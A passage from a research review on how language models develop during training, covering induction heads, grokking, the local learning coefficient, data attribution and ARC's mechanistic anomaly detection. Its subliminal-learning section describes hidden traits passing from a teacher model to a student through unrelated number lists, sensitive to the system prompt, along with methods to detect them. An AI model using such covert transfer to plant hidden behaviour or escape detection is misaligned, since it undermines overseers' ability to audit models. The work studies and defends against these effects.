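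In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Adding that output to a model's computation can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples. The two kinds of head are mostly distinct, but function-vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores and vice versa. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top heads of each kind except those that also scored highest for the other kind. They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

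Removing function-vector heads badly damaged the models' accuracy on tasks learned from examples. In models of more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. The score that Olsson and colleagues had used depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in most of the models, though the difference was smaller in larger models. Both teams could therefore be right about what they measured, because the two measures are different.

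Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Perhaps models need induction heads before they can develop function-vector heads, much as Saphra's imagined animal needs webbing before it can have wings. Yin and Steinhardt considered this plausible, but said that testing it would require suppressing induction heads during training.

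Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion weights each on the same text. One used the ordinary loss. For the other, they left out the loss on every token that an induction circuit could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of the text. At step 5,000, the ordinary model repeated a random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, and the altered one with 13.3%. A control model, trained without the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5%, so the drop was due to which tokens they left out.

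The altered model never went through the sudden change, yet it learned tasks from examples at about the same time as the ordinary model. On 34 tasks like the one with capitals, its final accuracy averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the team kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Some of the ordinary model's success had apparently come from copying a likely answer from the prompt.

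This is the same type of intervention as Chen and colleagues' suppression of syntactic attention, but this time the later ability survived. The experiment is strong evidence that learning tasks from examples does not require the abrupt stage. It doesn't prove that induction heads are unnecessary, because the altered model still developed a few weak ones and could copy to some extent by the end. The main comparison also uses only one random seed, although a comparison of larger models, with 2.8 billion weights, showed similar trends.

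Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the score based on the 50th and 500th tokens, using only cases where copying could predict neither token. Even the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement in these cases. The sudden improvement therefore occurs on repeated text, and it is visible in the average loss because repetition is so common. Olsson and colleagues made a related point, that the emergence of arithmetic would make only a microscopic change to the same curve.

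#### Predicting when the heads appear

Induction heads are also one of the few internal structures whose appearance researchers can predict from the training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with various batch sizes $B$ (the number of sequences per update) and context sizes $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence). They then fitted a formula for the number of updates before the heads begin to form:

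$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates but about nine times as many tokens. The formula's values had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed token counts in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

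Aoyama and colleagues also varied the text. Chunks with fewer repeated word pairs led to weaker heads but didn't clearly change when they appeared, and in sequences of 16 tokens or fewer the heads never formed. This is a good recipe explanation because it traces the mechanism to repetition in the data and predicts before a run begins when the mechanism will appear, which is what Biderman and colleagues ask of a science of training. But the researchers had to know the mechanism before they could look for it, and the copying rule came from Elhage and colleagues' earlier analysis of finished models.

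### Grokking

A network sometimes memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly starts solving examples it has never seen, which researchers call grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that in one such network the solution had been developing for thousands of steps before performance on unseen examples improved, even though grokking looks like a clear case of two stages separated by a jump.

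Their task was modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. The network was a one-layer transformer with, judging by its dimensions, a little over 200,000 weights. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others until about epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

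#### The algorithm

The team reverse-engineered the finished network and found that it adds numbers by rotating around circles. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network turns the input $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$. Its attention and MLP layers then combine them according to two standard identities. With $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, these are

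$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v$$

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The correct answer gets the highest score because it makes each angle a whole number of turns, where the cosine is largest.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of about 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of about −0.99. Adding several frequencies separates the answers better because only the correct one has a high cosine at all of them.

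This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. When the team kept only these frequencies, the test loss fell by 70%.

#### Two measures of hidden progress

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each checkpoint. They calculated the restricted loss by keeping only the five key frequencies in the network's output. This shows how well the partly formed algorithm would do without interference from memorised answers. They calculated the excluded loss by removing only those frequencies and testing the network on its training pairs. Removing them would hardly matter if the network had merely memorised the pairs, but the excluded loss would be high once the network depended on the algorithm.

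| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs, the network gradually switched from memorised answers to the general algorithm, but neither the training loss nor the test loss reflected the change. The sudden success on new pairs came only when the network removed what it had memorised. The likely cause is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each training step. The algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

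*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes grokking as a three-stage process, in a simpler, two-layer network. In that account too, weight decay removes the frequencies that the final algorithm doesn't use.

The weakness of these measures is that someone watching the run would not have known which five frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues found them in the finished network and then looked for them in earlier checkpoints. A third measure, of how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, avoids this problem, but it still requires knowing that frequencies matter, and it rose sharply only during cleanup. They acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work, applies to one task, and cannot predict when the sudden change will happen.

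Even similar tasks need different progress measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) extended the approach to other modular arithmetic tasks. The number of dominant frequencies tracked progress well for addition, but how strongly the weights favoured sines or cosines was a better measure for multiplication. Modular arithmetic is also unusual because researchers can test every possible input. With a language model, they have to choose a sample, and a progress measure for one mechanism would not track another forming at the same time.

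### The local learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability tries to understand models by studying how they develop. Researchers in this field have proposed a measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), for detecting a new stage without any knowledge of the mechanism. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour.

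#### What it measures

The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and its height is the loss at that setting. At the bottom of a valley, some directions lead steeply uphill while others stay almost level. The more level directions there are, and the flatter they are, the more ways the weights can change without making the model noticeably worse. Mathematicians call this degeneracy.

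The LLC measures degeneracy by volume. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the volume of the region of weights near the minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$ shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $\lambda$ is the LLC. With a single weight and a loss of $w^2$, the region is an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on the weight at all, the LLC is 0. A lower LLC therefore means a flatter valley, and can also be interpreted as a simpler model.

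Nobody can calculate this volume for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss over $n$ training examples, and the expectation is over weights $w$ near $w^*$. To find these weights, a sampler starts at $w^*$ and repeatedly takes small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise, while an extra term pulls it back towards $w^*$. If the valley is flat, the sampler can move around without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. If $n$ is a million, for example, $n\beta$ is about 72,000. If the average loss of the sampled weights is then 0.001 higher than the loss at $w^*$, the estimated LLC is about 72.

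There is a theoretical reason to expect stages in this number. In Bayesian learning, where one keeps a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it with data, the probability concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy. This is approximately

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. Since $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, accuracy matters more as data accumulates, and the probability can shift suddenly from a simple, less accurate solution to a more complex, more accurate one. Networks learn by gradient descent, though, and it is still a hypothesis that the same theory applies to them.

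#### The stages it finds

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of two small transformers throughout training. They treated each plateau in the LLC as a boundary between two stages, then looked for changes in the model that matched those stages.

One was a language model with about 3 million weights, two layers and no MLPs. In its first 900 steps it learned to predict word pairs. Between steps 900 and 6,500 it learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use word order. The two parts of the induction circuit began to form next, previous-token heads between steps 6,500 and 8,500 and induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The team found no significant change to match a fifth stage. The LLC rose in some stages but fell while the previous-token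 heads were forming, which suggests that the model was becoming simpler. The theory's standard examples do not account for such a fall.

This order agrees with the one other researchers found by comparing models with n-grams and scoring attention heads. The agreement is a useful check because the LLC uses neither method. The team also found, using another measurement, that the future heads started working together before step 6,500, when neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns had visibly changed.

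The second model had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to make the best guess it could without using the examples, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Over the next 280,000 steps it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs with unusually large values. During the same period the LLC fell and many weights in the model's final layers shrank to zero. The LLC is averaged over typical data, but it still changed while the model was losing an ability on rare inputs. The fall alone did not show what was getting worse, which the researchers found by testing unusual inputs separately.

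Hoogland and colleagues are cautious about their conclusions. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, but they applied the estimator at every checkpoint, where the model is usually not at a minimum. Their estimates were stable, and other random seeds gave similar stages. They have not shown that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, and they expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to create plateaus. To identify the stages, they also used measures that others had designed for known mechanisms such as induction heads. If a stage involved an unfamiliar mechanism, researchers might see from the LLC that something had happened but have no hint of what to look for.

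Barez and colleagues' warning about hindsight applies to these results, since the team located the plateaus after the runs had ended. The largest model Michaelov and colleagues studied was also about 4,000 times the size of this language model.

#### Measuring parts of a model

An LLC for a whole model can't show which part is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore varied only the weights of one attention head at a time, and also tried measuring the loss on particular kinds of text. In a language model with two layers, they could watch the heads grow apart and specialise. They also discovered a circuit for sequences of several tokens that nobody had identified before. The result is encouraging because it shows that the method can lead to an unknown mechanism, at least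 when researchers examine each head separately. (A tool called a crosscoder allows researchers to track features, rather than heads, across checkpoints.)

### Susceptibilities

The newest work in this programme borrows an idea from physics. Physicists learn about a material's internal structure by applying a small force, such as a magnetic field, and measuring the response, which they call the susceptibility. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies the same method to language models. The "force" is a slight change in the data, for example a little more computer code, and the response is the change in a loss associated with one component of the model. If $h$ is the size of the change in the data and $\phi_C$ is the loss for component $C$, then

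$$\chi_C = \frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h\big[\phi_C(w)\big]\bigg|_{h=0}$$

where the expectation is again over weights near the current ones. It would be expensive to repeat the sampling for every possible change in the data. Fortunately, the derivative equals a covariance that researchers can estimate from samples made with the original data. Roughly, they check whether the same small changes in the weights affect both the component's loss and the loss on the text of interest.

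Repeating this for many components and kinds of text gives a table of responses. Components with similar rows probably belong to the same structure. According to a summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), researchers have used such tables to separate functional modules in a small transformer. Researchers have also calculated responses for single tokens, grouped them into interpretable categories, and tracked how the groups developed during training. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the method outside language.

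Susceptibilities give much more detail than the LLC about where a change occurs and which text it concerns. The researcher does not need to know the mechanism, but does have to choose the components and the changes in the data. If the researcher does not include a certain kind of text, the table will have no column showing how the model responds to it.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* also points out that a susceptibility describes an average over hypothetical variations of the current weights. It doesn't describe what happens when training actually continues on different data, or establish whether two continuations from the same checkpoint would respond in the same way.

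*Patterning* (2026) provides a partial answer, because its experiments include real training. Its method starts from a desired change in a model's internal structure, uses susceptibilities to work out which training examples should count for more or less, and then trains a model on the reweighted data. In a small language model, this produced measurable changes of the predicted kind. In another experiment, networks had to judge whether parentheses were balanced, which they could learn to do with either of two algorithms. The researchers influenced which algorithm a network learned by targeting the algorithms' different LLCs. They adjusted the data only once, at the start of training, and have not yet developed a version that keeps adjusting it as the model changes.

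## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

A list of training stages summarises the effect of millions of examples. Training data attribution is much more specific, because researchers start with one behaviour and look for the training examples most responsible for it.

The simplest way to trace a behaviour is to search the training text for passages that match the model's output word for word, an approach that Barez and colleagues include in their survey. A match shows where the model could have learned the words, but the model might have produced them without that passage. Most researchers working on attribution therefore study how the behaviour would differ if training had given an example more weight or left it out. Retraining the model without each example in turn would show this, but that would take too much computation for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

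### Influence functions

Statisticians devised the standard estimate, the influence function, in the 1970s for much smaller models. Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on training example $i$, and let $\phi(w)$ be the behaviour expressed as a number, such as the probability of "Obama" after "Barack". Each example has a weight $\beta_i$ in the total loss, normally 1. The influence of example $i$ is the rate at which $\phi$ changes as $\beta_i$ increases:

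$$\text{IF}(i,\phi) = \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \beta_i} = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained model's weights. The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ is the direction that raises the loss on the example fastest. Counting the example more heavily in training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total loss, which measure how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the negative gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives the shift in the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. Then $\nabla\phi$ converts that shift into a change in the behaviour.

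Suppose a model predicts that rope sells for $w$ pounds per metre, and it is trained on three sales. Rope A was 1 metre long and cost £1, rope B was 1 metre and cost £3, and rope C was 2 metres and cost £4. The loss on each sale is $\frac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$, where $x$ is the length and $y$ the price. The total loss is lowest at $w = 2$, so the trained model predicts £6 for 3 metres of rope. This prediction is the behaviour to explain.

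The gradient of $\phi = 3w$ is 3. The Hessian is the sum of the squared lengths, $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$. For rope A, the gradient of the loss is $(2 \times 1 - 1) \times 1 = 1$, so A's influence is $-3 \times \frac{1}{6} \times 1 = -0.5$. Leaving A out reduces its weight from 1 to 0, which should raise the prediction by 50p.

| Sale left out | Gradient of its loss | Influence | Estimated prediction | Prediction after retraining |
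|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | £6.50 | £6.60 |
| B | −1 | +0.5 | £5.50 | £5.40 |
| C | 0 | 0 | £6.00 | £6.00 |

The estimates are close for single sales but can be far off for groups. Removing both A and C would leave only B, and the model would predict £9, but adding the scores for A and C implies a prediction of £6.50. The same problem arises with the many documents that contain "Barack Obama", none of which matters much alone.

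The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks have many flat directions (the degeneracy that the local learning coefficient measures), so the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the curvature in every direction. The Hessian's size is another obstacle, since a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. EK-FAC, one of the best approximations, splits the Hessian into blocks and represents each block by smaller matrices.

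### Two questions that researchers confuse

The effect of a training example can mean what would happen, on average, if researchers reshuffled the data and trained a new model without it. It can also mean what the example did to one particular model, given that model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often confuses the two.

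Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate them by splitting the error of a prediction. Let $f$ be the behaviour of a model trained on some altered dataset, and let $\hat f$ be a prediction of it made from the dataset alone. Averaged over random seeds, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

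A better method can shrink the first term. The second term is the variation between runs on the same data, which no method can predict from that data. It is zero if researchers fix the seed and ask only about one run.

If one in twenty models trained on the same data with different random seeds develops an odd habit, a developer planning the next model needs to know how changing the data would affect the risk, which is a question about averages across runs. Someone investigating the odd model needs to know which examples, in the order that run used them, produced the habit, and the answer may not hold for any other seed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect method for single runs would also answer the question about averages, because its results could be averaged over many runs, but a perfect method for averages would not explain a single run.

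Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates exactly how training examples influenced the final model in one run. It goes backwards through the recorded run and, at each step, calculates how a small change in an example's weight would have changed the update and, through it, the final model. To test the method, they removed random sets of examples, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. For an image classifier with 1% of its training data removed, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

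These results are remarkable, but attributing a single output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Accuracy also declines when researchers remove more of the data. The method needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures don't. A simple workaround is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but this leaves out the earliest data. Both tests on language models involved fine-tuning rather than pre-training, and all the tests measured losses on ordinary test examples rather than rare behaviour.

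### Why the order of the data matters

An ordinary influence function uses only the final weights. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that it therefore gives two copies of a document the same score even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end. This matters for large language models, which often see each document only once and stop training before they reach a minimum of the loss.

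The rope model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it starts at $w = 0$ and is trained on each sale once, with a step size of 0.2. In the order A, B, C, it predicts £5.26 for 3 metres, and without A it would have predicted £5.16. Rope A raised the prediction by 10p because the untrained model predicted a price of zero for it. In the order C, B, A, the model already predicts £1.88 for rope A before training on it, and A lowers the final prediction by 53p, from £5.64 to £5.11.

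Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of removing an example $z$ from step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps:

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx \eta_s\, \nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_T)^{\top} \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla \ell_z(\theta_s)$$

The gradient on the right comes from the step at which the model saw the example, and the product describes how every later step changed the resulting shift. In the order A, B, C, the step for B keeps 80% of A's contribution and the step for C keeps 20% of what is left, so 16% remains. Similarly, an early text about quantum computing will have less influence on the final model if many later texts teach the same things.

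Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of a public text collection. Average influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long period, and rose gradually towards the end. Biderman and colleagues are therefore mostly right that later data has more influence, but the very first batches are an exception. Choosing better batches during only the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing them throughout.

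### Influence at different stages

The same example can also help a model at one stage of training and hinder it at another. To study this, researchers need a measure of influence that works at any checkpoint, including those far from a minimum of the loss.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with a covariance:

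$$\text{BIF}(i,\phi) = -\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \phi(w)\big)$$

Researchers can estimate how much one example influences another by sampling weights near a checkpoint, as they do for susceptibilities. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together across the sampled weights, training on one should help with the other. Flat directions cause no difficulty because the method never divides by the curvature.

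Kreer and colleagues tested this by retraining an image classifier on random subsets of its data. The new method predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with small sets of data and slightly worse with large ones. When they fine-tuned the small language model Pythia-14M, it did worse than EK-FAC, probably because good samples are harder to get for language models. On the largest Pythia models, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, and in Pythia-2.8B it linked words such as "She" and the French "elle". Those links are plausible, but the team could not feasibly check the scores by retraining models of that size.

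Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used this measure to follow influence through training. They expected it to peak when a model moves from one stage to the next. Suppose that, around a transition, the sampled weights fall into an old solution $U$ with probability $\pi_U$ and a new solution $V$ with probability $\pi_V$. If $\mu$ is an example's average loss under a solution, the covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ gains the term

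$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

This term is largest when the two solutions are equally likely, and for the examples on which they differ most. A peak in influence can therefore help identify the examples involved in a transition.

Their first test used a tiny network that learned the features of eight living things. It learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. The "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to tell animals from plants, because both are animals, but hindered it while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. The team checked this by leaving "dog" out for 100 epochs at different times. Leaving it out around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about cats the most, and leaving it out around epoch 6,000 helped the most, as the influence scores had predicted.

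In Pythia-14M, opening and closing brackets helped the model learn about each other very early in training, but the effect soon reversed. The influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern grew until about step 30,000 and then declined, which matches other researchers' earlier findings about induction circuits in these models.

The most convincing experiment changed the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. Lee and colleagues multiplied the loss on tokens in repeated patterns by four for 500 steps, and varied when those steps occurred. Increasing this loss in the first 2,000 steps delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 it made little difference, and from step 4,000 it made the heads form sooner. The runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so the timing must have caused the differences, although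 a model trained from another seed might be sensitive at different times.

Some methods sum an example's influence over the whole training run. The total may be correct, but Lee and colleagues point out that opposite effects at different stages could cancel out. An example that was essential to one stage could then appear to have had no effect.

### Subliminal learning

Attribution measures how a training example changes the weights, which can be very different from what the example is about. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a striking example in 2025, called subliminal learning. A teacher language model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists can acquire the trait.

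Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except such numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 replies per dataset. They then fine-tuned the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction about the animal, on these replies. Finally, they asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each, and counted the answers that named the teacher's animal.

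The effect was large but very fragile. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A number called the rank limits how complicated the correction can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming a wolf was 8.9% before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was 1.0% at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. It did not appear for dolphins at any rank.

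The student's system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation, mattered even more. At rank 8, a student told that it was ChatGPT during both fine-tuning and testing named a wolf in 97.9% of answers. The same student did so in 0.9% of answers when the test prompt called it Qwen. The team switched the LoRA correction on and off at single words and traced most of the effect of Qwen's default prompt to the word "Qwen". A tester whose prompt was different from the one used in fine-tuning could have missed the trait.

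The claim in the title is too broad, because Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning methods. Other teams have reproduced the effect, though again with LoRA or only in open models. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found it in seven new kinds of task. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured changes in the probability of each possible answer in five models, using numbers, chemical symbols, computer code and other data. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own, so that a teacher that preferred emerald, for instance, could make its student favour green.

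#### Why the teacher and student must match

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves such a student towards the teacher. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $\delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output on some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The part of this movement that lies along $\delta$ is proportional to

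$$\delta^{\top}\big(\eta\, J^{\top}J\,\delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from unrelated weights, there would be no reason to expect a step in the same direction to produce the same trait.

The theorem covers one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many. It also assumes that the teacher has different weights rather than an extra instruction. It explains how a trait could pass through meaningless data, but the failures at high rank show that this does not always happen. Zhao and Zhong tested only matching pairs of models, as did Nief and colleagues, so their replications do not show how closely two models have to match.

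#### What a description of the data leaves out

"Ten thousand lists of three-digit numbers" describes the student's dataset correctly and completely, but nobody could predict from that description that the student would start to prefer wolves, and reading every list would not help. Nief and colleagues cite work that traces the effect to the small number of digits where the teacher chose differently than the same model would have without its instruction. When the researchers left those digits out of the loss, the effect vanished.

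This is a problem for explanations that describe training data by subject matter, but not for every explanation based on training. Someone who knew that the lists came from a wolf-loving copy of the same model would have had good reason to test for that trait.

### Known and unknown anomalies

An influence function doesn't use an example's meaning, so in principle it could trace the preference for wolves to particular lists of numbers. The investigator would set $\phi$ to the probability of answering "wolf" and rank the lists by their influence. The top-ranked lists would be the candidates, and the investigator could test whether the preference weakens when they are left out of training. With stagewise attribution, the investigator can also ask when those lists had their effect.

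Researchers have begun to use attribution this way. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies it to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains one version of a model slightly towards an output and another slightly away from it, then finds the training samples whose loss differs most between the two. The method can trace the style of a free-form answer as well as a fact, and its scores agreed strongly with the results of retraining from scratch. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), attribution's distinctive use is explanation, since the examples that influenced a model most in the past may not be the best ones to show it next.

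Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training examples, so removing one early example would change many of the later ones. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) is about the limits of attribution in this setting.

All these methods need the investigator to supply $\phi$. Someone who hasn't thought to ask about wolves has no function to differentiate. They could default to average loss, but a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million hardly affects the average, so the highest-scoring examples would be those that shape the model's usual behaviour. Trying every possible behaviour is infeasible, even with a method that needs far less compute than MAGIC. The investigator also has to choose the right context. With the wrong system prompt, the probability of "wolf" would have looked normal or even low.

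Egan and colleagues look for traits that nobody has named by comparing changes in weights rather than tracing examples. The suspect teacher generates datasets for several different tasks, and they fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average change in the weights and $S$ the matrix that records how the changes vary between datasets. They calculate the direction $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, which gives less weight to changes that differ between tasks and more to those that are consistent across datasets. Then they exaggerate the change in that direction and read what the model writes. In their tests, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

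The method produces a direction whether or not there is a trait, so a person still has to recognise the trait in the model's answers. It also misses traits that pass unevenly from one dataset to another. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because a student that acquires a trait unreliably will not show it across many contexts. But this reasoning does not cover a behaviour confined to rare inputs, which could do serious damage without appearing anywhere else.

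## The case for explaining the finished computation alone

Attribution starts from a behaviour someone has already noticed. But Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wanted to catch a model producing an acceptable-looking output for an unusual reason even if nobody knew what to look for. His 2022 essay on mechanistic anomaly detection, about joint work with Mark Xu, treats a model only as a set of weights. ARC argues that the weights "screen off the training process", so it should be possible to explain anything the model does without mentioning training.

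### What "screening off" means

The phrase "screens off" comes from probability theory. One fact screens off a second from an outcome if someone who knows the first learns nothing more about the outcome from the second. For example, a person's own blood-group genes screen off their parents' genes from their blood group. The parents' genes explain how the person came to have that blood group, but a doctor who knows the person's genes can work out the blood group without knowing the parents' genes.

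For a model with weights $w$ and training history $h$, the claim is that the probability of an output $y$ on an input $x$ satisfies

$$P(y \mid w, x, h) = P(y \mid w, x)$$

A computer running the model uses only the weights and the input, plus perhaps some random numbers to choose between likely words. So if two companies arrived at exactly the same weights through different training, their models would behave identically on every input.

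The argument shows that the weights and the input contain everything needed to explain an output, but not that anyone can find the explanation. A researcher who has the weights but can't make sense of them may still learn a lot from the training history, and ARC itself now plans to monitor training. The argument also leaves open why training produced these weights and whether another model trained the same way would behave similarly.

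### The diamond in the vault

ARC's main example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras pointed at it. A model can predict very accurately what the cameras will record, and the owner wants to use its predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But a plan may lead to pictures of a diamond either because the diamond is still there or because someone has tampered with the cameras or left a fake. This is a case of eliciting latent knowledge (the "ELK" in the essay's title), the problem of extracting information that a model represents internally but that its outputs don't show.

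A prediction that the diamond will stay in view is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form an image of a diamond, the views from different angles have to agree, and the diamond has to stay in the same place. The teleological explanation is that training made the model match reality, and real recordings have these regularities.

That explanation is true, but it is equally true when someone tampers with the cameras. If a thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of each lens, the cameras will record a diamond. A model that predicts a diamond will then have a low loss, because it accurately predicts the recordings, which is what training rewarded. Saphra's account of the prinia's egg is also teleological, and it explains well why the markings exist. But the vault's owner wants to know how one particular prediction came about.

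A mechanistic explanation depends on how the model works. A simple model might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist. A more complex one might simulate physics, so that the diamond stays in the picture because the cameras receive light from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the usual explanation is false.

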